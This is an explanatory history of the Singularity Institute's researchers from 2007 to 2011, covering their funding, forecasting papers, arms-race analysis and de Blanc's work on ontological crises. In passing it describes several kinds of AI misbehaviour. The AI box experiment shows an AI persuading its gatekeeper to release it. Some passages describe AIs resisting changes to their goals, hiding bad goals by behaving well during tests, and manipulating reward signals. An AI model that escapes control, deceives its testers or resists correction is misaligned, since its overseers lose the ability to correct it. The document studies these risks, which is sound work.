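# The Singularity Institute's research staff, 2007–2011

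## Who were the researchers, and what were they supposed to achieve?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Between about 2007 and 2011, Yudkowsky's fellow researchers there were Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Steve Rayhawk, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff. They wrote about how fast AI might advance, arms races to build it, what goals a machine might have, and whether it would keep them.

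The staff's worry began with an argument that Michael Vassar, SIAI's president from 2009, summarized in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own intelligence, and the improved machines can do the same again. SIAI called the rapid growth that might follow an intelligence explosion. If the resulting system had goals that were bad for people, they might never be able to correct those goals. The staff therefore treated AI as an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They hoped to avert this danger with Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as it changes itself.

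SIAI's early tax filings gave its purpose as creating such a system. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute changed the wording in 2007 to include supporting research and a research community, and in 2010 it added the general aim of improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology. Donors paid for most of this work. The investor Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 of other donors' gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and remained a major funder throughout the period.

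SIAI spent only part of its money on research. It also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, and supported Less Wrong, a website about clear thinking that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director said the institute had spent 12 years largely on "movement-building".

### Vassar's plan of February 2009

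Vassar came to the presidency from an online music licensing firm. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, and had informally supported the institute for years. He set out his intentions in a 2009 open letter, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*. (The institute's pages from before 2013 now have "MIRI" in place of the original "SIAI".) He wanted more published research from inside and outside the institute, modeled on two chapters that Yudkowsky had contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume from Oxford. He promised to recruit more research fellows, the institute's term for its supported research staff, and to look for outside scholars to support with grants. He also mentioned a project to collect expert opinion on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

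A few weeks later SIAI invited skilled volunteers to apply for a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some chance of staying on. One possible project was writing papers to "seed academic literatures" on AI risk. The suggested topics included the speed of an AI takeoff, the economics of AI software engineering, and the kinds of goals that machines could easily come to have. A few people in a rented house could not work through all these questions. As the word "seed" suggests, the plan was to write enough for academics to find the questions and take them up.

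Donors could back the plan directly. Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* reported that in early 2010 five sponsors put up $100,000 to match other gifts, and SIAI published a list of research proposals for people to fund. Two of the sponsors, Rolf Nelson and Henrik Jonsson, also co-authored SIAI papers. Donors, volunteers and researchers were often the same people, which makes the staff list harder to draw up than one would expect for such a small group.

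### The staff

Salamon was at work by February 2009, though her exact starting date is uncertain. In his letter, Vassar credits her, Rayhawk, Nelson and Thomas McCabe with a software tool that combined a user's judgments about future technology and showed where they were inconsistent. That spring she screened volunteers' applications. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, lists her as a research fellow in 2009. She also spoke that year on technological forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. MIRI now lists her as a director on its board.

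Shulman's position is the most confusing. An undated biography from World Transformed lists him as a research fellow at SIAI, with a philosophy degree from Harvard and time at New York University's law school, the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the law firm Reed Smith. He had known Yudkowsky's work since at least August 2005, when he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked Shulman, the human gatekeeper, into releasing it. But Luke Muehlhauser, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, told supporters in December 2011 that SIAI had hired Shulman as a researcher only at the end of that summer, and that his earlier papers were volunteer work. Muehlhauser had just become executive director and had worked with everyone concerned, so his account probably deserves more weight than the undated biography, which may describe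 the months after the hire. If he was right, Shulman was not on SIAI's payroll in 2009 and 2010, when he was one of its most prolific authors.

De Blanc wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility in 2009, while he was a Visiting Fellow. Visiting Fellows were volunteers who lived and worked with SIAI for a week to a few months. By February 2011 SIAI counted him as a research fellow, but the date of the change is unclear. Rayhawk, like Salamon, was present by February 2009. He was first author of a conference paper on AI forecasting that July, but his formal title is also unclear.

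Herreshoff worked more closely with Yudkowsky than with the others. Yudkowsky's essay *Say Not "Complexity"* describes their first meeting. Herreshoff had competed in national mathematical and computing olympiads, which was enough for Yudkowsky to consider him further. Yudkowsky later took him on as an apprentice, and they worked on AI theory together for a year, probably before April 2009, when Yudkowsky finished the series that includes the essay. A commenter on the 2011 review of SIAI's finances wrote that the pair's AI work was in a separate "box" from the Summit and the volunteers, and that people criticized Yudkowsky more often for too much caution and secrecy about it than for too little.

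Ben Goertzel was nominally in charge of research from 2007, when he became director of research, but none of these people seems to have worked on his projects. At SIAI he worked only on OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, and he gave up the post in 2010 after the institute had turned away from OpenCog.

### The institute at work in February 2011

The best description of the group comes from a critic, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. He interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI in February 2011 and wrote up the conversation. Murray and Amy Willey, SIAI's chief operating officer, then added corrections.

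Salamon and Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas wherever they might fit in academia. De Blanc and Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a person, but were now preparing for an AGI conference that Google was to host that year. De Blanc had submitted a paper, Rayhawk was writing a position paper, and both were working on demonstrations. Yudkowsky, the senior researcher, was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts that would make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Murray ran the Visiting Fellows program. Herreshoff does not appear in the notes.

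| Person | Work in February 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Books on rationality | About $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar | President | About $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Academic publishing | About $36,000 a year |
| Peter de Blanc | Conference paper and demonstration | $1,500 a month, room and board |
| Steve Rayhawk | Conference paper and demonstration | $1,500 a month, room and board |
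| Jasen Murray | Visiting Fellows program | $1,500 a month, room and board |
| Carl Shulman | Academic publishing | None listed |

These are rough figures from a conversation, and Karnofsky and Willey agreed to leave them rough, but they are consistent with each other. The four salaries total $226,000 and the Visiting Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, which leaves less than $100,000 for everything else in a total of about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

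Salamon, de Blanc and Rayhawk together received about $72,000 a year in cash, a seventh of total spending. Including Yudkowsky's salary would more than double that, but he was then working on the books. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than the three together were paid in a year. SIAI spent little on these researchers, which is relevant to judging what they produced.

The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more funding. They were still preparing for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the team. Their top theoretical priority was to work out how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

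### Publishing to gain standing

The papers were meant to build the institute's reputation as well as answer questions. Murray and colleagues told Karnofsky that the purpose of publishing was to raise the group's prestige and engage other intellectuals. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the institute likewise argued that published research would make it more credible, and added that this credibility would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. This was sensible for an organization that hoped one day to hire a team of first-rate programmers and mathematicians.

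On GiveWell's blog (2010), Karnofsky had already written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that he did not see SIAI as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In the interview he explained why. He knew too little about AI to decide on the arguments alone, and the people who knew more seemed mostly to ignore SIAI or disagree with it. So he looked for other evidence that its staff had rare insight and ability. He reasoned that people with these qualities should be able to achieve something that many had tried and few had managed, such as a patent, a commercial product or a strong publication record. He saw little of this at SIAI. Its publications were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance.

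Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists eight papers from 2009 and 2010. Five went to conferences on computing and philosophy, and SIAI issued the other three itself. All eight are short, at about 1,800 to 3,700 words. Shulman's first journal article, written with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in 2012. A short paper can contain an important idea, but it is weak evidence of the sort Karnofsky wanted, because an outsider cannot tell from the venue alone whether the idea is any good.

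SIAI's staff accepted most of this. They pointed to two supporters, Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had searched the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and had not found one. They said their push to publish in academic journals was exactly the kind of challenge Karnofsky wanted them to take on. Like him, they rejected Pascal's mugging, the argument that a project deserves support however small its chance of success, so long as the stakes are large enough. They blamed their thin record on changes of direction, citing Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had started and then dropped. But SIAI canceled Flare in 2003, so it can hardly explain the research staff's publication record after 2007.

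The staff disagreed outright with Karnofsky about patents and products. SIAI's mission was to see Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, and the staff feared that publishing knowledge generally useful for building AGI would help careless developers as much as careful ones. Karnofsky thought they could avoid this danger by working in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, where success would bring in money and prestige and test whether their insights were real. The staff were not persuaded, but said they were still discussing it among themselves.

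The fear is a serious reason to hold back a method of building AGI, but not papers on forecasting, arms races or the theory of goals. SIAI never claimed it was, since it was trying to publish those papers. Secrecy did make the group harder to evaluate, however. If it could not show its best technical work, a donor in Karnofsky's position had no way to tell a brilliant team from a mediocre one.

Muehlhauser arrived in spring 2011 convinced that SIAI should publish in journals, but by the end of the year he had changed his mind. He told supporters in December that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read the journals, that reviewers disliked ideas that sounded strange, that much of an author's work went into revisions after the ideas were already on paper, and that publication could take from four months to two years. He preferred working papers and blog posts, with a journal article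 where the extra effort was small. These are good reasons if the aim is to solve problems quickly, but weaker ones if it is to persuade outsiders, since a working paper on SIAI's own website would not have persuaded Karnofsky. Muehlhauser also complained of a shortage of writers, which had little to do with journals. He estimated that SIAI had the ideas for 30 to 40 papers but too few people to write them.

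## How suddenly did they expect AI to advance, and what dangers followed?

In October 2010 members of the group took two papers to a conference in Munich. The papers dealt with how abruptly AI would advance once it reached the human level, whereas SIAI's forecasting tool, The Uncertain Future, was for estimating when advanced AI might arrive. If the advance took decades, people could notice and correct mistakes, but if it took weeks, they would need to have the AI's goals right beforehand. Shulman also studied what governments might do if they expected a sudden advance and each wanted to achieve it first.

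### An early, gradual advance or a late, sudden one

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, among others, had made versions of it. It has two premises:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than a human brain has will become cheap within several decades.
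2. Once that much processing power is cheap, people will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades.

Anders Sandberg, Shulman's co-author from Oxford, explained their response on a blog the day after the talk. They found the hardware forecast plausible but were less sure that cheap hardware would lead to working software. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but new software had often helped more. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which adding researchers would not speed up much. Researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they design the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people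 working for ten. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) gives later dates than the paper, with cheap human-level hardware by 2040 and an intelligence explosion by 2070.

Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would follow if hardware was the real obstacle and what would follow if software was, so they did not need to settle which it was. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer, and the AI will use nearly all the computing power they have. They will be unable to run many copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they succeed, they have far more computing power than one AI needs. This surplus, the hardware overhang, lets them copy the AI at once,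 speed it up or run a bigger version.

As an illustration with simple numbers, suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that a project with a fixed budget can now afford just enough hardware to run one human-level AI. If the software is already available, the project can run one copy. If the software takes another ten years, computing power per dollar will have doubled five times, and the same budget will run 32 copies. A 20-year delay means ten doublings and 1,024 copies.

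So the explosion should be fairly gradual if the software comes early and sharp if it comes late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. Slow progress in AI is therefore little reason for comfort, since every disappointing decade would add to the overhang. After many failures, few people would be prepared for a success. They would have little time to make the AI safe, and whoever succeeded first would have a large advantage and a motive to cut corners.

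Sandberg had no good remedy. Governments could slow the improvement of hardware, but few would want to. They could build institutions to restrain an arms race, but few people would pay for protection against something that looked unlikely. Researchers could also try to develop whole brain emulation (a program that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain) while hardware was still scarce. But if the neuroscience were slow, hardware would accumulate in the meantime, creating an overhang for emulations too.

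But if software progress is slow because extra researchers help so little, a thousand copies of an AI researcher should not help much either. Salamon and Bostrom partly answered this objection in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract that cites Shulman and Sandberg. Besides copying an AI, its owners could run it faster than any human thinks, and they could edit and test variants of it as they would any other software. Self-improvement would add to the effect. Salamon and Bostrom thought comparatively few scenarios lacked a fairly rapid transition, but not so few that they could be ignored. Faster thinking gets around a shortage of ideas, but it helps less with experiments that need a lot of computing time.

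### The argument and recent AI

Sandberg's summary assumes that a project able to build the first human-level AI will have little computing power left for copies, but today a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run each copy with a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it simultaneously. Li and Bye (2026) calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced worldwide over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models.

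This undermines the reassuring half of the 2010 argument, because the overhang can occur without any delay. Even if hardware is the limit and researchers train a human-level AI on the first day they can afford to, the same machines can run a very large number of copies once training ends.

It does need machines that people can spare, however. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term by how much hardware people could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. In 2026 chips were already in use, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running AI models seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company that wanted to run a million AI researchers would have to take the chips from paying customers, which it might well do if the researchers were good enough. Power, cooling and buildings also take time to expand, and *Recursive Criticality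 of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models them as a cap on how much of its software a developer can use.

Capacity is also growing faster than in the illustration above. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how many agents the world's AI chips could run. At 4.6× a year, a two-year delay would multiply capacity by about 21, instead of doubling it as in the illustration. The comparison is loose because Li's figure includes the effect of buying more chips, while the illustration holds the budget fixed.

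Recent AI progress has come mostly from software rather than hardware, according to people close to it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, puts the share of progress from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. Shulman and Sandberg were right that software often matters more. But progress has been fast and fairly steady, whereas Sandberg expected a software bottleneck to make it slow and intermittent.

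One reason may be that hardware helps people find better software. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan still called it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Under this formula, if the copies in the illustration multiply research labor by 32 while computing power stays the same, software progress speeds up about 6.7 times. If they multiply labor by 1,024, progress speeds up about 45 times. Both gains are large, but far smaller than the increase in labor.

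The formula lets labor make up for a shortage of computing power without limit, which may be too optimistic. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general model, in which a number σ measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, more AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, and an explosion from software alone is at least possible. If σ is below 1, the lack of chips eventually limits the research effort. An explosion would then require each improvement in algorithms to make the next one so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a constant number of human researchers. This seems unlikely, because it would mean that an explosion didn't require AI researchers at all. Whether copies alone could produce a sudden advance therefore depends mainly on σ.

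In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organization Forethought takes the possibility of such an explosion seriously. It points out that better training methods and designs could make AI systems much more capable without new chips. Shulman and Sandberg's scenario left out this possibility because its intelligence explosion could go only as fast as hardware allowed.

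AI has begun to speed up AI research before it can replace researchers, which is some evidence for a gradual start. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR, an AI evaluation group, found most informative. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli put the share below half, because a company has a strong incentive to buy its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

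### Does intelligence have a simple design?

The other Munich paper, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), approached suddenness by asking whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or are a collection of special tricks. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had leaned toward principles. He guessed that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the big project coming after the breakthroughs. Some psychologists compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

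Salamon and colleagues called the first possibility high intelligibility. If it held, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Neuroscientists who understood why the brain works could build something like it before anyone managed to copy a whole brain. AI systems would be much better than people at designing their successors, and growth past the human level could be sudden. But people might also understand the systems' designs well enough to show that they were safe. If intelligence is instead a collection of many separate tricks, progress should be gradual and the resulting systems too complicated to prove anything about.

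The theoretical evidence was mixed. Given infinite computing power, a learning program that fits in 100 lines of code can eventually predict any data source as well as any other computable method. So general learning has at least some simple structure, but this doesn't show that a learner that runs on real machines would also be simple. The "no free lunch" theorems also show that no learner does better than the rest in every possible world. A learner succeeds because its guesses suit the world it is in, so general intelligence is possible only if the world has regularities that turn up almost everywhere.

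The authors looked to animals for more direct evidence. They argued that if intelligence came from special tricks, evolution could not produce a cleverer animal only by adding more of the same brain tissue, just as half of the Manhattan phone book gives you no simple way to produce the numbers in the other half. Yet brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it cannot be very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. But nervous systems themselves may have been a very unlikely accident, which would suggest that intelligence is hard to evolve.

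People's abilities were harder to interpret. Humans are excellent at seeing and finding their way but poor at long mental arithmetic, and they often handle abstract subjects by picturing them. This suggests that evolution produces specific skills more easily than general ones, and that a creature with enough specific skills can approximate general intelligence. The history of AI also included both general methods, such as Bayesian networks, and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank.

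Salamon and colleagues concluded only that the evidence "weakly" favored intelligibility and a fairly abrupt advance, and they called the evidence extremely preliminary. Even that conclusion may be a little too strong. If evolution can make a brain cleverer by adding more of the same parts, engineers may be able to improve an AI by adding more hardware. The design would be simple, but progress would follow the hardware, gradually and visibly. This is close to one of the routes that Salamon and colleagues had contrasted with a breakthrough.

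Recent AI also shows that a simple method need not produce a transparent result, though Salamon and colleagues had linked the two. The basic procedure for training a language model is simple to state: predict the next piece of text, then adjust the network to do better. Kaplan reports that developers can use the error on this task to forecast how strong a model will be, but the forecast does not explain how the model works. He also discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories should stop at agreed limits until they can better understand and monitor their systems. Such limits would be far less necessary if simple training produced networks that people could read. Salamon and colleagues' hope for safety depended on transparency, so evidence that learning is simple gives it little support.

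### Arms control and arms races

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined regulation as a response to the prospect of a sudden advance. The paper began with writers who wanted governments to slow AI down so that people had time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that countries would compete and regulation would fail, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had sometimes failed. Shulman then looked at how AI differs from the nuclear case. One relevant difference is how well governments can detect secret work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites the paper for the point that private developers will find it harder to hide as government surveillance improves.

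Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who then worked at a company called InhibOx, developed the comparison in a 2011 extended abstract. They worried more about the speed of research after an intelligence explosion than about drones and other automated weapons, since a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. If AI made military research 100 times faster, for example, a country with a six-month lead would gain 50 years' worth of progress before its rival began, and might be able to disarm the rival safely. Leads of this length are ordinary. Even with a great deal of help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

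A race would also make an accident more likely. The country that wins gets most of the benefit, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, so each country has reason to accept more risk than is good for the world. In Shulman and Armstrong's example, more computing power lets AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise it closely. The countries that worry least about the danger, or are most optimistic about it, will be the most willing to make this trade and so the most likely to lead. Testing may not reveal that a system has bad goals, because it could behave well while it was weak.

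They also described a mathematical model of the race, in which the chance of disaster depends on the number of competitors, how much speed a team gains by taking risks, how strongly the teams prefer a safe AI, and how much luck affects when each team finishes. A team gains less from skimping on safety if luck largely decides the winner.

All this gives countries a stronger reason to agree on AI than they had with nuclear weapons, but an agreement would be harder to enforce. Bombs need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, but AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout a country. A government caught cheating on a nuclear treaty can be punished, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish. The one solution they saw was for an early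 AI to give some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those countries could then use it to enforce safety rules and take the next steps slowly.

The case for a decisive lead depends on the case for a sudden advance. If AI speeds up research by half, a six-month lead equals nine months of progress at the earlier pace, which is unlikely to let the leader disarm its rivals. Verification also looks somewhat easier than it did in 2011, at least for the largest projects, because they now need enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Better algorithms could reduce that advantage over time. The military question is still open. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on topics including whether general AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

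### Groups of emulations

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related brain emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Shulman examines which minds would win in a competition and what they would do with their power. SIAI's volunteers also worked on the economics of software minds. The paper's title page lists Shulman as a Visiting Fellow, which is consistent with Muehlhauser's statement that the early papers were volunteer work.

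Shulman reasoned that because people work much better at some times than at others, the owner of an emulation could save it at its most alert, make a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. He thought this might multiply output severalfold. The owner could also try different kinds of teaching on thousands of copies, keep the one that learned most and delete the others. An emulation that cared about its own survival would resist all this, but a member of a superorganism would consent.

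Shulman suggested that some people might consent to deletion if a copy from the night before carried on. He pointed to a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers who answered thought, or leaned toward thinking, that the person survives. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Only a few willing people would be needed, because one person can supply any number of copies.

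Owners would then make more copies of an emulation as long as each earned more than its computer cost to rent, and competition would push wages down to the bare cost of running one. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. In an economy that could double every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. It would also face a frightening enemy. Ordinary people would see the loss of 90% of their population in a war as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

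Shulman thought superorganisms could make the world either safer or more dangerous. If copies of one trusted emulation were regularly replaced with the saved original, their loyalties would not drift. A government could staff its army and police with them, and use them to maintain either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two hostile countries could use them to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search both countries and could send out only short public messages. The inspectors would then return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. This is an ingenious answer to the verification problem in the arms control work, though it requires both countries to trust the software that runs the inspectors.

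The mechanism is clear, but Shulman had no measurements of how large the gains would be and described the paper as a very brief sketch. If saved copies were only slightly more productive, or if most of the gain came from methods that worked equally well on self-interested emulations, superorganisms would have less of an advantage and a country would lose less by banning them. Shulman advised choosing, testing and training the first emulations carefully, so that any group that came to dominate would have values close to human ones. This would have to happen before competition began, because an employer under pressure would copy whichever emulation worked hardest.

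## Can an AI keep its goals when it changes itself or its model of the world?

Giving an AI good goals at the start is of little use if it loses them later. There is a simple reason to expect it to defend them. An AI that wants to cure diseases can predict that it would cure fewer if someone changed its goal to making money, so it has a reason to prevent the change. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions in this way. (A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is.)

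An AI could want to keep its goal and still fail. De Blanc studied an AI that discovers that the things its goal refers to do not exist. Herreshoff and Yudkowsky studied how an AI could be sure that a rewritten version of itself would pursue the same goal.

### Goals in an outdated model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an AI that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The AI then learns quantum physics. Its new model has no clearly defined atoms and may not include them at all, so the AI can no longer work out how well it is doing. De Blanc called an agent's model of the world its ontology, and this situation an ontological crisis. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't compare outcomes and so can't plan.

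Programmers could prevent such crises by never letting the AI change its ontology, but the AI would then be weak. They could instead define its goal in terms of its sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when its ontology changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, tries to maximize the numbers in a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an AI care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the AI may try to manipulate. An AI whose goal was to make a thermometer read 20 degrees could warm the thermometer instead of the room.

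He proposed translating the goal instead. Programmers would write a utility function for a simple model they understood, and a program would translate it to other models. In practice they might do this for many possible models before turning the AI on. The paper deals with one old model and one new one.

### Matching the new model to the old

De Blanc worked with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world changes state or stays the same, and the agent's sensors give a reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and readings.

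The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can divide a new state among several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t that it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

If φ divides a new state equally between old states worth 0 and 10, for example, the new state is worth 5.

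De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models were identical except for the names, φ should match the names up, and if they were nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To measure how close a map comes to this, he added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. For example, to predict what happens when the agent moves left in the new model, you translate its state into the old model, move left there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the sensor readings should match too.

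De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare an approximate set of probabilities q with the true set p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero if the two are the same, and large if q gives a low probability to something that often happens. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns. He chose φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

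Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It sometimes got stuck on inferior answers, so he ran it ten times and took the best result.

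| New cell | Old cell it maps to | New utility | Chance of returning to the same new cell after translation to the old model and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The map also gives sensible values for a more gradual goal. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

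De Blanc wrote that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which come back as themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but not of the new middle cell, which is more likely to come back as either of its neighbors than as itself. (He printed a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 comes back as cell 1, but multiplying his matrices gives 0.001.) The maps also make poor predictions for the middle cell. An agent that moves right from it should certainly arrive in cell 4, but simulating the move in the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end almost 0.5.

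These errors do no harm because the agent's sensors identify the right end directly. But this also makes the example too easy, because an agent whose only goal was for its sensors to report the right end would have behaved just as well, and de Blanc had rejected goals of that kind.

### When two states look the same

Suppose instead that an AI guards a closed display case containing either a real diamond or a glass copy. The two look the same to its sensors, and nothing it does turns one into the other. The programmers give the diamond a utility of 1 and the glass 0. The AI then adopts a new model that also has two states, P and Q, which look alike and never change into each other. One map sends P to the diamond and Q to the glass, and another does the opposite. Both fit perfectly, with a total divergence of zero, so a program that starts from random maps is equally likely to find either,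 and half the time the AI will end up preferring glass.

De Blanc's first requirement makes this unavoidable, because a map based only on structure cannot distinguish two states that have the same structure. If the AI could heat the stone and see whether it cracked, the states would behave differently and the method could match them correctly. Without such a test, the method needs other information.

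Examples can provide it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses cases that two ontologies both describe to define a translation between them. Each ontology turns a case ξ into a list of numbers, λ̂(ξ) in one and λ(ξ) in the other. A linear function Ψ counts as a translation only if Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every case. In the display case example, a single stone that the programmers had identified in both models would rule out the wrong map. But someone has to supply the examples, which is hard if humans can't understand the new model.

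A small error in translating an AI's goal can be more dangerous than a large one. An AI whose goal had turned into gibberish might act so strangely that people would switch it off. An AI that kept nearly all of its original goal would pass more tests, and people might give it a lot of power before they found out what was missing. An AI that saw no way to affect whether its new goal was achieved might still gather resources in case it was mistaken.

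De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped others would find better ones. The method takes too much computation for large models, and he left open how to handle continuous models, new sensors or motors, and time steps of different lengths. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, as when a believer loses faith in God.

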